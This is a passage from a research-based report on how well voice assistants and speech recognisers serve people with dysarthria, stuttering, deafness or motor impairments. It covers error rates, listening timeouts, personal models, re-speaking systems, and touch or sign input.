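| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| *Multimodal language models* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
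| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

The severity of the dysarthria affected accuracy far more than the choice of service did. For mild dysarthria, most services came close to their usual error rate on typical speech, which is below 5%. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong on average, and the language models had no advantage.

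Some of the language models' errors were avoidable. GPT-4o transcribed 38 of the 284 severely dysarthric utterances into another language. A short instruction to transcribe the English word for word largely stopped this and reduced its error rate to between 53% and 55%. The same kind of instruction didn't help Gemini with severe dysarthria, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse on moderate dysarthria. Testing such instructions is up to developers, because smart speaker owners can't change how the recogniser is instructed.

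Accuracy for severe dysarthria also varied widely around the average. Across all eight services, about 10% of the transcripts were perfect and 28% reached the 100% cap on the error rate. A person with severe dysarthria may therefore have a few phrases that work, which is a good reason to test phrase by phrase. Accuracy also differed a lot between people with the same severity label. AssemblyAI got 36% of the words wrong for one severely dysarthric speaker and 65% for another.

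Recognition would probably be worse in a kitchen than these figures suggest. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones close to the mouth. Alsayegh and Masood also excluded phrases shorter than three words, so the results don't cover "stop" or "yes". The services may have changed in the year since they were tested, and none was a complete voice assistant with a wake word and a time limit.

### Two older tests of complete assistants

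Vigouroux and colleagues tested a complete assistant by inviting seven people with various disabilities to control a fully equipped experimental flat in France through Alexa on an Amazon Fire TV Cube. The setting was realistic, though none of the participants lived there. Alexa correctly recognised 76.03% of the 146 utterances, which seems respectable for the time.

Most recognition failures involved the two participants with speech impairments, both of whom had cerebral palsy. Alexa recognised none of a 19-year-old student's four attempts, and the student did not want to continue. For a 39-year-old woman, Vigouroux and colleagues report a failure rate of 53.2% in their results and 46.8% in their conclusion. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably her success rate. Alexa failed on either 22 or 25 of her 47 utterances, even though the experimenter woke the device for her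 every time. That leaves at most nine failures among the other five people's 95 utterances, a success rate above 90%, so the overall average of 76% does not describe any participant's experience very well.

The student said he would still prefer voice if it worked, because it would be more efficient when he was tired. A person may therefore still have a use for speech control after a failed test.

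Pronunciation was a much smaller problem in a 2020 study by Masina, Orso and colleagues, in *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users*. They asked 16 people from an Italian day centre, all with motor impairments and related language difficulties, to give commands to a Google Home. On average 58.5% of attempts succeeded. The researchers sorted 182 errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
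|---|---|
| Wrong wording or word order | 41.2% |
| Speaking too early or too late | 40.7% |
| Misunderstanding the experimenter's request | 10.4% |
| Pronunciation | 7.7% |

The participants' articulation problems were mostly mild, which helps to explain why pronunciation accounted for a low share of errors. Many of the wording errors were like "put the red the lamp", which a generative assistant could probably interpret correctly. The 2020 success rate may therefore be too pessimistic about how current devices handle wording, but this is no reason to expect better timing.

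Masina and colleagues then looked for abilities that predicted success. A psychologist and a speech therapist assessed each participant without knowing how the session with the device had gone. The two measures that stood out were the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test of memory, attention and language, and a therapist's four-step rating of how well the person could repeat sentences. Each additional point on the examination was associated with 3.7 percentage points more success, and each step on the rating with 22 percentage points more. Loudness was not in the final model.

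It makes sense that both matter, since the user has to remember a command and then say it. But the researchers chose these two from ten measures using data from only 16 people, and choosing measures this way usually exaggerates how well they predict success. Masina and colleagues recommend a score of at least 24 on the cognitive test for effective use. They also suggest that someone with normal speech who scores below 18 could still succeed more than half the time, but their participants averaged 26, and few, if any, can have scored that low. A therapist could use the two measures to guess who will need more help, but they are a poor reason to refuse someone a speaker, because a week's trial would show directly whether that person can use it.

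The participants rated the device 9.4 out of 10, although about four in ten of their attempts had failed. Anyone running a home test should therefore ask whether the person likes the speaker and also count how often it works, without treating either result as evidence of the other.

### Broader collections of speech

The most convenient remedy for the user is a recogniser already trained on recordings of many people with unusual speech. The Speech Accessibility Project collects such recordings. Its contributors have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or have had a stroke, and they record themselves at home on their own devices. Staff from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft co-wrote Zheng and colleagues' account of the project's first competition.

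That 2025 competition used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The winning team's system had a word error rate of 8.11% for people whose speech was not in its training data, compared with 17.82% for unmodified Whisper. The result is good but narrow, because people with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the speech. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that therapists rated most of the recordings as close to fully intelligible.

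A second competition is under way. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) describes the speech in it as more diverse than in the first, and teams can also enter systems that transcribe while the person is still talking. Nguyen and colleagues trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people and reached a word error rate of 11.69%, compared with 21.53% for the organisers' baseline. The test is harder than the one behind the earlier 8.11%, so the higher rate does not mean that recognition has got worse. Only 13 of the 193 people in the two new test sets have Parkinson's disease, while 58 have cerebral palsy. The scores so far cover only one of those sets.

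Training reduced errors most for the speakers Whisper had recognised worst. Nguyen and colleagues grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper did on them and measured character error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but with letters. On sentences that were not in the training data, training cut the error rate from 2.4% to 1.9% in the easiest group and from 51.9% to 30.6% in the hardest, which is still nearly one letter in three. Speed no longer looks like an obstacle. The live versions ran on ordinary processors, and the typical delays to the first word and to the final text added up to about 0.9 seconds.

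For a household, Nguyen and colleagues' most useful finding is that the system made fewer errors on sentences the same person had already recorded. The character error rate was 0.75% on a fresh recording of a sentence that the same person had already said in the training data, and 5.02% on new sentences from people in that data. Some of the difference arises because the repeated sentences were often short commands and the recordings came from the same sessions. Still, a person who mainly wants to call four relatives and play music needs perhaps thirty phrases, and could record each several times in an afternoon. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that such personal recordings help, but they did not test whether the remaining errors are few enough for everyday use.

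### Models tuned to one speaker

Condado also trained a recogniser on his own speech. In late August and early September 2026, he wrote 765 passages in European Portuguese and read them aloud into an ordinary webcam's microphone. The recordings averaged 16 seconds each and totalled 3 hours and 22 minutes. Recording that much at twenty minutes a day would take about ten days, not counting rests or writing time. It could take much longer for someone whose speech muscles tire quickly.

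He used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. This method needs much less computing power than retraining the whole model, and it reduces the risk that the model merely memorises a few hours of speech. He did the work on a desktop Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, so no recording left his control.

Lobo wrote 100 new test sentences without having seen the training material, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% for the larger Whisper model and from 49.2% to 17.0% for a smaller one. If errors were independent, a five-word request would be transcribed correctly about half the time at 12.4%, compared with one time in six at 30.4%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, an error rate that works well between people may frustrate someone giving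 commands, because a human listener can work out what "I want I scream" means, while an assistant that receives the wrong name may call the wrong person.

Condado and Lobo published their code and a step-by-step procedure so that families can repeat this. It is not yet clear whether families can, because nobody else has followed the procedure, and Condado has a doctorate and has been programming since childhood. He made all the recordings in a quiet office, and the model does noticeably worse in noisy places.

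Other people's recordings can complement the user's own. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on one dysarthric person with models that learned from other dysarthric speakers first, and saw value in combining the two approaches. Their best results cut the average word error rate from 71% to 32%, which still leaves about a third of the words wrong.

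Users can also record their speech gradually, as part of daily life. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) describes a single speaker with up to 100 hours of recordings, and a phone app that gathers more whenever the user corrects a transcript. Few people could read aloud for 100 hours, but many could correct a few sentences a day if the system already worked well enough to be worth using. Whether users should have to do this work is a question of both fairness and engineering.

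### Systems that re-speak unclear speech

A re-speaking system recognises what someone says and repeats it in a clear synthetic voice. Condado built one, called AVoz, using his personal model. He presses a large button on his phone, speaks and presses it again. The phone sends the recording to his computer and then reads out the transcript, on average 1.85 seconds later on a local network. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to colleagues. He still speaks in his own voice first, and he can repeat himself if he hears a mistake in the synthetic version.

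AVoz needs all the recordings used to build the personal model, and a computer that stays switched on. Re-Sonance, a Mandarin system by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), needs no training recordings from the user. It transcribes speech with unmodified Whisper, corrects the transcript with a large language model and reads out the result. The researchers measured errors on recordings of 30 people, ten at each of three severity levels, and asked 20 listeners to rate samples from ten people.

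| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, Whisper alone | 21.6% | 23.7% | 83.8% |
| Word error rate, Re-Sonance | 13.7% | 17.9% | 84.4% |
| Intelligibility out of 5, without the language model | 3.24 | 3.14 | 1.09 |
| Intelligibility out of 5, Re-Sonance | 4.79 | 4.55 | 1.24 |

The language model helped when most of the words were already right, but not with severe dysarthria, where it had almost no correct words to work from. Listeners still rated the severe group's output 4.36 out of 5 for naturalness, though only 6.1% of it matched what the speaker had meant. This is a serious risk in conversation, because the other person can't tell from a smooth voice that the sentence is wrong. A user who can't easily interrupt could be taken to have said something quite different from what they meant. Such a system should let the user check a sentence before anyone else hears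 it, at least when the sentence is important.

Re-Sonance took about 0.8 seconds to process each second of speech, or roughly eight seconds for a ten-second clip. That may be fast enough for a prepared talk, the use Wu and colleagues had in mind, but it is slow for conversation at dinner. They tested it on recorded clips and did not observe anyone using it in a conversation.

Neither team tried its system on a smart speaker. Either system could work in principle, since one of the Echo reviewers gave commands through a speech-generating device, and a synthetic voice pronounces "Alexa" the same way every time. But the man who wants to phone Anna may not need a full re-speaking system. A few recorded requests that play at the press of a button, as in the system by Lancioni and colleagues, would be enough to start the call.

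## Giving people enough time to speak

The published recognition tests mostly used recordings of whole sentences, which do not test endpointing, the way a device detects that someone has finished speaking. A recogniser that can transcribe "call my sister Anna" perfectly does not help if the device stops listening after "call my".

### How an assistant detects the end of a turn

The simplest method is a timer. Software divides the incoming sound into very short windows and classifies each as speech or silence. The timer starts at the first silent window and resets whenever speech resumes. If it reaches a set limit, the device stops recording and sends the recording to be interpreted.

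When people talk to each other, the gap between one speaker and the next usually lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds, although producing an utterance takes 600 to 1,500, according to *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025). Listeners must therefore predict when a turn will end and prepare their reply before then. A timer can't make that prediction, and the length of a silence is weak evidence that someone has finished. Addlesee and Eshghi (2024), in *You have interrupted me again!*, point out that even in ordinary conversation, pauses within a turn are longer on average than the gaps between turns.

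Fluent speakers rarely reach a voice assistant's time limit, but it can run out during a block, when a person who stutters knows the word but can't say it. People with dementia also pause more often and for longer than others. *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models for Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) found this pattern for pauses of more than 0.8 seconds in recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease.

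*Speech and Language Practitioners' Experiences of Commercially Available Voice-Assisted Technology* reports that speech therapists also use assistants with people who communicate through AAC devices. Someone who composes a whole request before playing it should have little trouble, because the synthetic voice speaks it without long pauses. But if the assistant asks a follow-up question, such as "Which Anna?", it may stop listening while the user is still composing an answer. A device that speaks each word as the user selects it would have the same problem within a single request, because of the pauses between words.

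### Telling three failures apart

A voice assistant can seem rude when it misses its wake word, stops listening before the user has finished, or talks over the user, but these problems need different remedies.

If a device misses its wake word, it does not respond. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), a study by Apple, 25 of 61 people who stutter said that wake words worked only sometimes, rarely or never. *Cripping AI* (2026) notes that a person who stutters can sound fluent by replacing every word they block on. They cannot do this with a fixed wake word. Having the device wait through longer pauses may not help if it does so only after it has woken. The user needs a different wake word or a button. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* lists Alexa, Amazon, Computer, Echo and Ziggy as choices, which at least begin with different sounds.

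When the device stops listening too early, it wakes normally but then answers only half the request or says it didn't understand. A longer listening time helps with this problem.

When an assistant ends a user's turn too early, it often talks over them as well, which does further harm. Someone in the middle of a stuttering block can't easily speak over a loud synthetic voice, so the rest of the sentence may be lost even if the microphone is still on. The assistant has to wait longer before replying, and stop talking at once when the user resumes.

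### What a longer wait costs

Suppose a man has a 2-second block before saying "Anna", his sister's name. If the assistant ends a turn after 0.8 seconds of silence, it cuts him off during the block. A 3-second limit lets him finish, but the assistant then waits an extra 2.2 seconds after every turn, including those without a block. Over a 20-turn chat, that adds 44 seconds of silence. Asking the assistant to call his sister takes only one turn, so the longer limit delays the call by only 2.2 seconds.

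Apple's researchers measured the trade-off on 5,370 recorded requests from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter. Their endpointer estimated how likely the speaker was to have finished, and stopped listening once the estimate passed a threshold. The standard threshold cut off about 3% of requests from the general population. The researchers then used recordings from other people with a mild, moderate or severe stutter to set three higher thresholds.

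| Threshold set for | Requests cut off | Median delay after speech | Delay exceeded by 1 request in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

For seven of the 41 people, the standard threshold cut off more than half of their requests. People who blocked more tended to have more requests cut off (a correlation of 0.64), but prolonged sounds had no clear effect.

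Longer delays can save time overall by preventing failed attempts. Suppose each failed attempt wastes eight seconds, including the assistant's useless reply. At a cut-off rate of 23.8%, a speaker loses about 2.5 seconds per successful request to failures. The threshold for a moderate stutter reduces that to about 0.2 seconds, saving 2.3 seconds for 1.7 seconds of extra waiting. Someone whose requests fail half the time loses eight seconds per success and has far more to gain. A fluent speaker loses only about a quarter of a second to cut-offs, so the longer wait would add more time than it saved. Makers therefore have good reason to let users choose their own limit instead of looking for one that suits everybody.

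The calculation assumes a second attempt is no harder than the first, which is probably too optimistic for people who stutter. One participant in Apple's survey said being cut off "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

### Three weeks with a speaker that times out

*Exploring Smart Speaker User Experience for People Who Stammer*, by Bleakley, Rough and colleagues (2022), gives the fullest account of this at home. The researchers recruited 12 people who stammer, or stutter, through the British charity STAMMA, and 11 took part after the introductory session. Ten received a Google Nest Mini. The other, who found speaking extremely difficult, received a Nest Hub, which has a touchscreen. For three weeks in the summer of 2021, participants kept diaries of what they asked for, what went wrong and how they dealt with it. Halfway through, the researchers asked them to add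 a calendar event, play a game and make a shopping list. Nine also answered questions about the experience at the end.

Many participants described the Nest timing out. When one participant's speech blocked, either silently or with a repeated sound, the Nest treated this as the end of the request. Another prolonged the first sound of "OK Google" and found that the device had stopped listening before the word was over. The same person said of human listeners: "People don't stop listening when I can't get a word out." Participants could also feel more at ease with people by mentioning their stammer, but they had no way of telling the device about it. A few found that the Nest waited longer than other devices.

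Earlier failures made later ones more likely, because some participants began to expect trouble with a request and then blocked on words they could normally say. One tried to plan around an expected stammer, but muddled the sentence and the request failed. Participants tried repeating themselves, choosing easier words, breathing deeply and speaking slowly and with control. Slow speech worked well for one person but unreliably for another. Many kept to commands they knew they could say, so others in a household could see a smart speaker used every day without noticing how many requests its owner avoided.

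The Nest rarely gave a reason when it failed. One participant had to ask for something three times, apparently with the same fluency each time, and never learned why. Bleakley and colleagues conclude that participants tended to blame their own speech rather than the device, and that this harmed their self-image. The study had no fluent comparison group, so it can't show that people who stammer blame themselves more than fluent speakers do. Still, someone who has often had to repeat things to strangers might understandably blame their own speech for an unexplained failure.

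Some participants found it harder to speak to a voice assistant when other people were present. One spoke to the Nest fairly easily alone in a bedroom but stammered much more when giving the same commands to a HomePod in the family kitchen. Others blamed the added urgency they felt when people were listening. People who stammer may therefore find an assistant harder to use with their family than alone, even though relatives are there to help. Several participants valued practising difficult sounds with the speaker because it "wouldn't judge".

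The researchers collected no audio, so they could not count the cut-offs, and they did not measure how severely anyone stammered. They also asked about difficulties in the diary nearly every day, which may have made problems more prominent. But larger surveys support the main finding. In Apple's survey, 36 of the 59 people who answered the question said that being cut off kept them from using assistants more. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and found that about 42% used no voice-based AI tools. Those who used them complained that assistants stopped listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses.

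### Predicting the end from words and pitch

An endpointer can use what the person has said as well as how long they have been silent. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) trains a system to end a turn only if the words so far are complete in meaning and are followed by at least 0.3 seconds of silence. The system should keep listening after "and then..." but respond after "that's everything", even if the speaker later continues.

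A rule of this kind could keep the assistant listening through a long block after "call my...", but it would not help a man who blocks before his sister's name, because "call my sister" already sounds complete. *Less can be More* (2026) describes the general problem that one turn in conversation usually contains several stretches that could each stand as a finished sentence. In its tests, adding the length of the silence and the fall in the speaker's pitch reduced false detections.

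Predicting when a speaker will finish has so far saved little time. In a simulation with Turkish conversations, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) reports that a language model shortened the delay by about 0.09 seconds at the same rate of interruptions. People with a moderate stutter needed well over a second more than the standard threshold gave them. Apple's endpointer, which also used the likelihood that each word was the last, still cut off nearly a quarter of their requests at that threshold. It was trained on speech from the general population, whose pauses are little help in recognising a block.

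### Settings and buttons

Amazon introduced an option for its speakers to listen for longer in 2021, after customers asked for more time, and left it off by default (Ubergizmo, 2021). The setting is now called Adaptive Listening and also works with Alexa+. *This One Alexa Setting Can Stop Your Echo From Interrupting You* (Bizzaco, 2026) recommends it to anyone who pauses between words or phrases. In the Alexa app, it is under More > Settings > Accessibility > Adaptive Listening Mode, where users select the devices it should apply to. On an Echo Show, it is in the device's own accessibility settings.

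Amazon's *Turn Adaptive Listening On or Off* warns that the setting may slow the conversation, but does not say how many seconds it adds. A family can find out whether the extra time is enough by repeating the ten-phrase home test with the setting on, including a few requests in which the person typically blocks. Amazon's *What Speech Accessibility Options are Available for Echo Devices with a Screen?* says the feature also lets Alexa recognise different speech patterns, but the instructions for turning it on mention only more time, so families cannot count on it to solve recognition problems too.

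Adaptive Listening applies to a device rather than a person, so everyone who uses that speaker gets the slower pace. Turning it on only in the bedroom of the person who stutters would favour the fluent speakers in the kitchen, where the family spends its time together. It seems fairer to try it in the kitchen first and see whether anyone minds.

A single fixed setting also works poorly for people whose speech changes from day to day, as two thirds of Apple's participants said theirs did. *Accessible voice UX*, a guide from the Australian accessibility consultancy CANAXESS, recommends that listening time adapt to the situation and that users be able to override it. An assistant that learned only from successful requests might wrongly shorten its listening time, because a user who had given up on difficult phrases would appear to need less time.

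A button that marks the end of a turn removes the need to guess when the user has finished speaking. On some phones, including iPhones, the user can hold a button while speaking and release it when done. All 27 of Apple's participants who had used this found it useful, and 14 called it extremely useful. Some said it removed the worry about blocking as well as the cut-offs. Holding the button also replaces the wake word. Condado's re-speaking app similarly has a large button that he uses to start and stop it.

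The user must be able to reach and press the button, which rules it out for some people with motor impairments and makes a speaker across the room much less convenient. Amazon offers a button for talking to Alexa in its app and on some tablets, but buyers should check what such a button does. If it only starts the recording, it replaces the wake word but leaves the silence limit in place.

### Voice models that can listen while they speak

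Some newer voice models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time, so they don't need strict turns. Tests from 2026 suggest that many of them still answer too soon when a speaker pauses.

*D2* (2026) presents a model that responded after 99 to 100% of finished turns, usually in about half a second, but stayed silent in only 19 to 21% of artificial pauses in the middle of a turn. A competing model, BayLing-Duplex, stayed silent in 72% of these pauses, but it missed about one in seven finished turns and took more than five seconds to respond. The new design evidently still has the old trade-off between responding quickly and waiting through pauses.

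*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems available in spring 2026 on recordings of real speech. Twelve people made 100 recordings of requests, such as booking a flight, with natural hesitations, pauses and changes of mind. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime interrupted least, in 13.5% of turns, and Ultravox most, in 47.9%. Even GPT-Realtime fully completed only 56% of the tasks in which the speaker paused mid-sentence, its lowest score for any type of disfluency. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, but it failed to respond properly in 22 of the 100 cases.

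A user might tell a generative assistant, "I stutter, so please wait until I've finished." *Instruct-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions of this kind on six full-duplex systems, using synthetic voices. When told to listen silently until the user had clearly finished, Gemini Live did so in 72.4% of cases. This was 3.5 percentage points better than without the instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. The same instruction improved the choices of human volunteers by 38.6 points.

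Gemini Live was much more likely to stay silent during some types of pause than others. It stayed silent in 83% of cases when the speaker stopped to think without signalling it, and in 63% when they filled the pause with sounds such as "um", but in only 8% when they first asked it to hold on. The test counts even a brief "mm-hm" as a failure, so some of these responses may have been harmless or even reassuring. Still, explaining a stutter to an assistant may not change when it responds.

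None of this is direct evidence about stuttering. *D2* and *Instruct-FD* used artificial pauses or voices, and Lin and colleagues describe their speakers by language background without mentioning anyone who stutters. A block can last longer than an ordinary hesitation and sound quite different, so assistants may well interrupt people who stutter more often than these studies found. Research on stuttered speech has mostly had other aims. Of the 228 papers that Toyin and colleagues reviewed, 170 dealt with identifying stuttering, and fewer than a fifth reported working with people who stutter or speech therapists.

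### Correcting a mistake without starting again

Even an assistant that gives people enough time to speak will sometimes mishear them. Repeating a whole sentence is hard for someone who has just struggled to say it, so the assistant should keep the part it got right and ask only about the rest.

Users need to know what a mistake was before they can correct it. One of Bleakley's participants gave the example of asking where to buy chips and hearing about the best place to buy sheep. Unlike a general apology, the wrong answer at least shows which word to say more clearly. The request history in the app is little help in the middle of a conversation. A screen can show the transcript at once, and a speaker without a screen can read back the important detail, as in "Calling Hannah". The read-back takes a second or two, which is worthwhile before a call but hardly before a song. Bleakley and colleagues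 also propose a "what went wrong?" command, which would tell the user whether the device had timed out, misheard a word or been unable to carry out the request.

The user should then be able to say "No, Anna" without having to repeat "call my sister". Current voice models can't be relied on to handle such corrections. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-Realtime completed 59% of the tasks in which speakers corrected themselves mid-sentence, and a system that chained separate recognition, language and speech models completed 18%. CANAXESS recommends that people also be able to choose between possible interpretations or correct a word by touch or typing, because asking them to speak again can repeat the problem that caused the error.

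If the device has cut the user off, it can ask for just the missing part. After "Call my...", it might say "Call your...?" and wait. Addlesee and Eshghi tested this approach on large collections of artificially shortened questions and statements, and found that asking recovered the meaning better than having a model guess the rest of the sentence. They also collected 3,000 examples of how people phrase such questions. Only larger language models could produce suitable ones, and only after seeing some of these examples. The researchers had people with dementia in mind, but their evidence comes from written sentences, so it doesn't show whether such a question would help or distract someone who is searching for a word.

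People who stutter have another reason to prefer an open question to a guess. One of Apple's participants was tired of people trying to speak for them and did not want a voice assistant to do the same. The assistant can ask "Call your...?" and let the user finish the sentence, instead of guessing "Call your sister?" Some may welcome the guess because saying "yes" takes less effort, so users should be able to choose.

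Before relying on a device for calls, families can test how well it clears up an unclear request. With two contacts called Anna in the address book, the person asks to call Anna and waits for the assistant to ask which one. They pause deliberately, then answer by voice. If the device has a screen, they run the test again and answer by touching the name. The device passes if the call goes through each time without the person having to repeat the wake word or the request.

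## Providing ways to take part without speech or hearing

Extra listening time doesn't help people who can't speak, whose speech the assistant never recognises, or who can't hear the reply. Speech and hearing difficulties need separate solutions. A deaf woman with clear speech may need only captions, while a hearing man with severe dysarthria may instead need a button that plays a recorded request.

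### Getting a request to the assistant

The usual substitute for speech is a touch screen. Amazon's *What is Tap to Alexa?* describes a mode for Fire tablets and Echo devices with screens that lets the user make a request by touching a tile, or by selecting "Ask Alexa" and typing. The mode also supports Bluetooth switches, which are buttons for people who can't aim at a small target. Both Alexa+ and the original Alexa list it under Settings > Accessibility, according to Amazon's *Turn Tap to Alexa On or Off*. An Echo without a screen doesn't offer it, so a household where someone may need to touch or type needs a Fire tablet or an Echo with a screen.

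Other methods still use the microphone, but a recorder, a speech-generating device or a relative makes the request aloud for the user. This can work with any smart speaker, even one without a screen.

The typing and re-speaking speeds in the table below come from *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026). The rate for speech-generating devices comes from *Why So Serious?* (2024), a study of joking through AAC.

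| Method | How the request arrives | What the user must manage | Speed | Use in company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | Through the screen | Seeing, reaching and touching the tile | One touch if the tile exists, longer through menus | Choosing music or starting a call unaided |
| Typing | Through the screen | Spelling and accurate touch | Three to four times slower than speaking | Making any request, including unplanned ones |
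| Switch | Through a screen or phone that offers choices in turn | One reliable movement | About ten seconds to reach a fourth choice | Calls and messages without a touch screen |
| Recorded phrase | A recorder plays it aloud | Pressing the right recorder | One press and a few seconds of playback | Calls to people chosen in advance |
| Speech-generating device | The device says it aloud | Selecting words or a saved phrase | 12 to 18 words a minute when composing | One voice for the assistant and the family |
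| Re-speaking | A person or an app repeats it clearly | Speech that the helper can follow | About five seconds, including Alexa's response | Joining in by voice with a helper |
| Signing | A phone camera and software turn it into text | Signing in view of the camera | Faster than typing English in tests | Using the language of a signing household |

### The Echo Show study

Many deaf people speak, but researchers have studied them less than they have studied signers. DeVries and colleagues, most of them at Gallaudet University in Washington, recruited 20 adults who used spoken English every day or wanted to use it with an assistant. Ten identified as deaf, eight as hard of hearing and two as deafblind. They were 20 to 75 years old, with a median age of 26. All but one had a hearing aid or a cochlear implant, and all also used American Sign Language (ASL).

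Each participant tried three ways of controlling an Echo Show that captioned its replies. They practised each method for about five minutes and then did ten set tasks with it, such as changing the colour of a lamp. The order of the methods varied between participants.

In the first method, participants spoke to Alexa directly. In the second, they spoke towards a webcam, and a researcher in another room repeated the request to Alexa through a loudspeaker. The researcher stood in for re-speaking software, which would have needed hours of training on each voice. A trained person probably understands deaf speech better than current software does, so the second method was close to a best case for re-speaking.

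In the third method, a language model, GPT-4o, suggested commands on a tablet. It based them on the person's earlier commands, a list of typical tasks and the equipment in the room. For example, the user might touch "Set", then "Set a timer", then a length of time, and confirm the command, which the tablet then spoke to the Echo. The screen showed eight suggestions at a time and a button to stop Alexa. Users could also type commands instead of choosing from the suggestions.

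| | Own speech | Re-spoken by a researcher | Touch prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (0–100) | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Standard deviation of that score | 15.9 | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| Would recommend, minus would not | −5 | −40 | −10 |
| Participants who found it easiest | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Average time to Alexa's response | 2 s | 5 s | 8–10 s |

The three usability scores did not differ significantly, and all fell below 70, the average for systems tested on this scale. The methods may still differ in usability, because a study of 20 people whose scores varied so much could easily have missed a difference that matters.

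Alexa's recognition of speech varied far more between participants than average usability scores did between methods. Alexa made no errors for ten participants, and its word error rate was under 10% for another five and higher, up to 31%, for three. For the remaining two it was 100%, and Alexa often failed to recognise even the wake word when they said it. Participants whom Alexa recognised better tended to rate speaking to it as more usable (a correlation of −0.51 between errors and usability). One participant it recognised well said, "I could have been doing this all along and I just had no idea." Another participant, whose hearing colleagues in a government job had understood their speech, found that Alexa did not.

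These results are much better than an older figure in *Alexa, I Wanna See You* (2024), where the word error rate was 77% for deaf and hard-of-hearing users and 18% for hearing users. This is probably partly because commands are short and predictable, so the software has fewer plausible words to choose from. DeVries and colleagues also removed filler words and false starts before scoring, because Alexa tends to ignore them. And people who expected Alexa to misunderstand them may not have volunteered for the study. Still, a deaf person who speaks has good reason to try the ten-phrase home test before paying for anything else.

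Participants disagreed most about re-speaking. Some loved its accuracy, but others couldn't tell during the delay whether the system had heard them or they should repeat themselves. One participant suggested captioning the re-spoken words, which would also reveal mistakes.

More people found touch easiest than found either kind of speech easiest, yet more than half responded negatively when asked about it as an alternative to speaking. Delays help explain the negative responses. Each set of suggestions took about two seconds to arrive, and a command could need three or four touches. The suggestions also changed position from one request to the next and sometimes did not include the setting a person wanted. Fixed tiles for favourite requests would avoid most of these problems, and one participant asked for something similar.

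The study used set tasks and the original Alexa, and nobody tried the three methods in a conversation with friends or relatives. It therefore provides much more evidence about operating lamps and timers than about social contact.

### Signing to an assistant

*Assessment of Sign Language-Based versus Touch-Based Input for Deaf Users* (Tran, DeVries and colleagues, 2024) similarly compared input methods for deaf people who mainly sign. The 23 participants signed to an Echo Show while a hidden interpreter voiced their commands, and they also used Tap to Alexa and a set of smart-home apps. Signing scored 71.6 for usability, Tap to Alexa 61.4 and the apps 56.3. The three scores differed significantly overall (p = .015), but no two differed significantly from each other after correction for multiple comparisons. When asked directly, all but one participant said they wanted to use ASL.

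The recordings show what a sign-based assistant would have to handle. Without being told to, participants waved at the camera 60 times to get Alexa's attention, as they would with a deaf person. The interpreter stayed silent, so the waves had no effect. Across the 19 usable recordings, people used 246 different signs, of which 117 were essential to the commands. Some signs had several meanings. The sign for "hunger" can also mean "wish", so a request for the film *The Hunger Games* made sense only in context.

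Signing can also be more practical than touch when someone's hands are dirty. In a simulated kitchen described in *Sign Language-Based versus Touch-Based Input for Deaf Users with Interactive Personal Assistants* (2024), participants got their hands messy before giving commands. DeVries and colleagues report that participants strongly preferred signing to touch, and that 85% were highly interested in an assistant that recognised ASL.

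Those studies simulated sign recognition, but a limited version is now on sale. In August 2026 Google added ASL-to-text input to Gboard, its phone keyboard, and to its transcription app on the Pixel 11. 凤凰网's *手语人工智能首次进入消费级* (2026) reports that the model learned from 100,000 hours of data in more than 50 sign languages, and that in tests, signing was faster and more pleasant than typing English. The phone sends the positions of points on the signer's body to Google's servers, but not the video. On 1 December Google began extending the feature to some other Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones, according to Schenck's *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter* (2026).

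Since Gboard produces text, a signer could in principle use it to write a request in an assistant's app. This still falls well short of signing to a smart speaker across the kitchen, and Amazon's lists of accessibility options for the Echo don't include signing. Glenn (2026) reports in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* that people can use Google's tool for web searches and messages. It would be suitable for requesting a song or sending a greeting, but people shouldn't rely on it to call for help.

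### Following the reply and the people in the room

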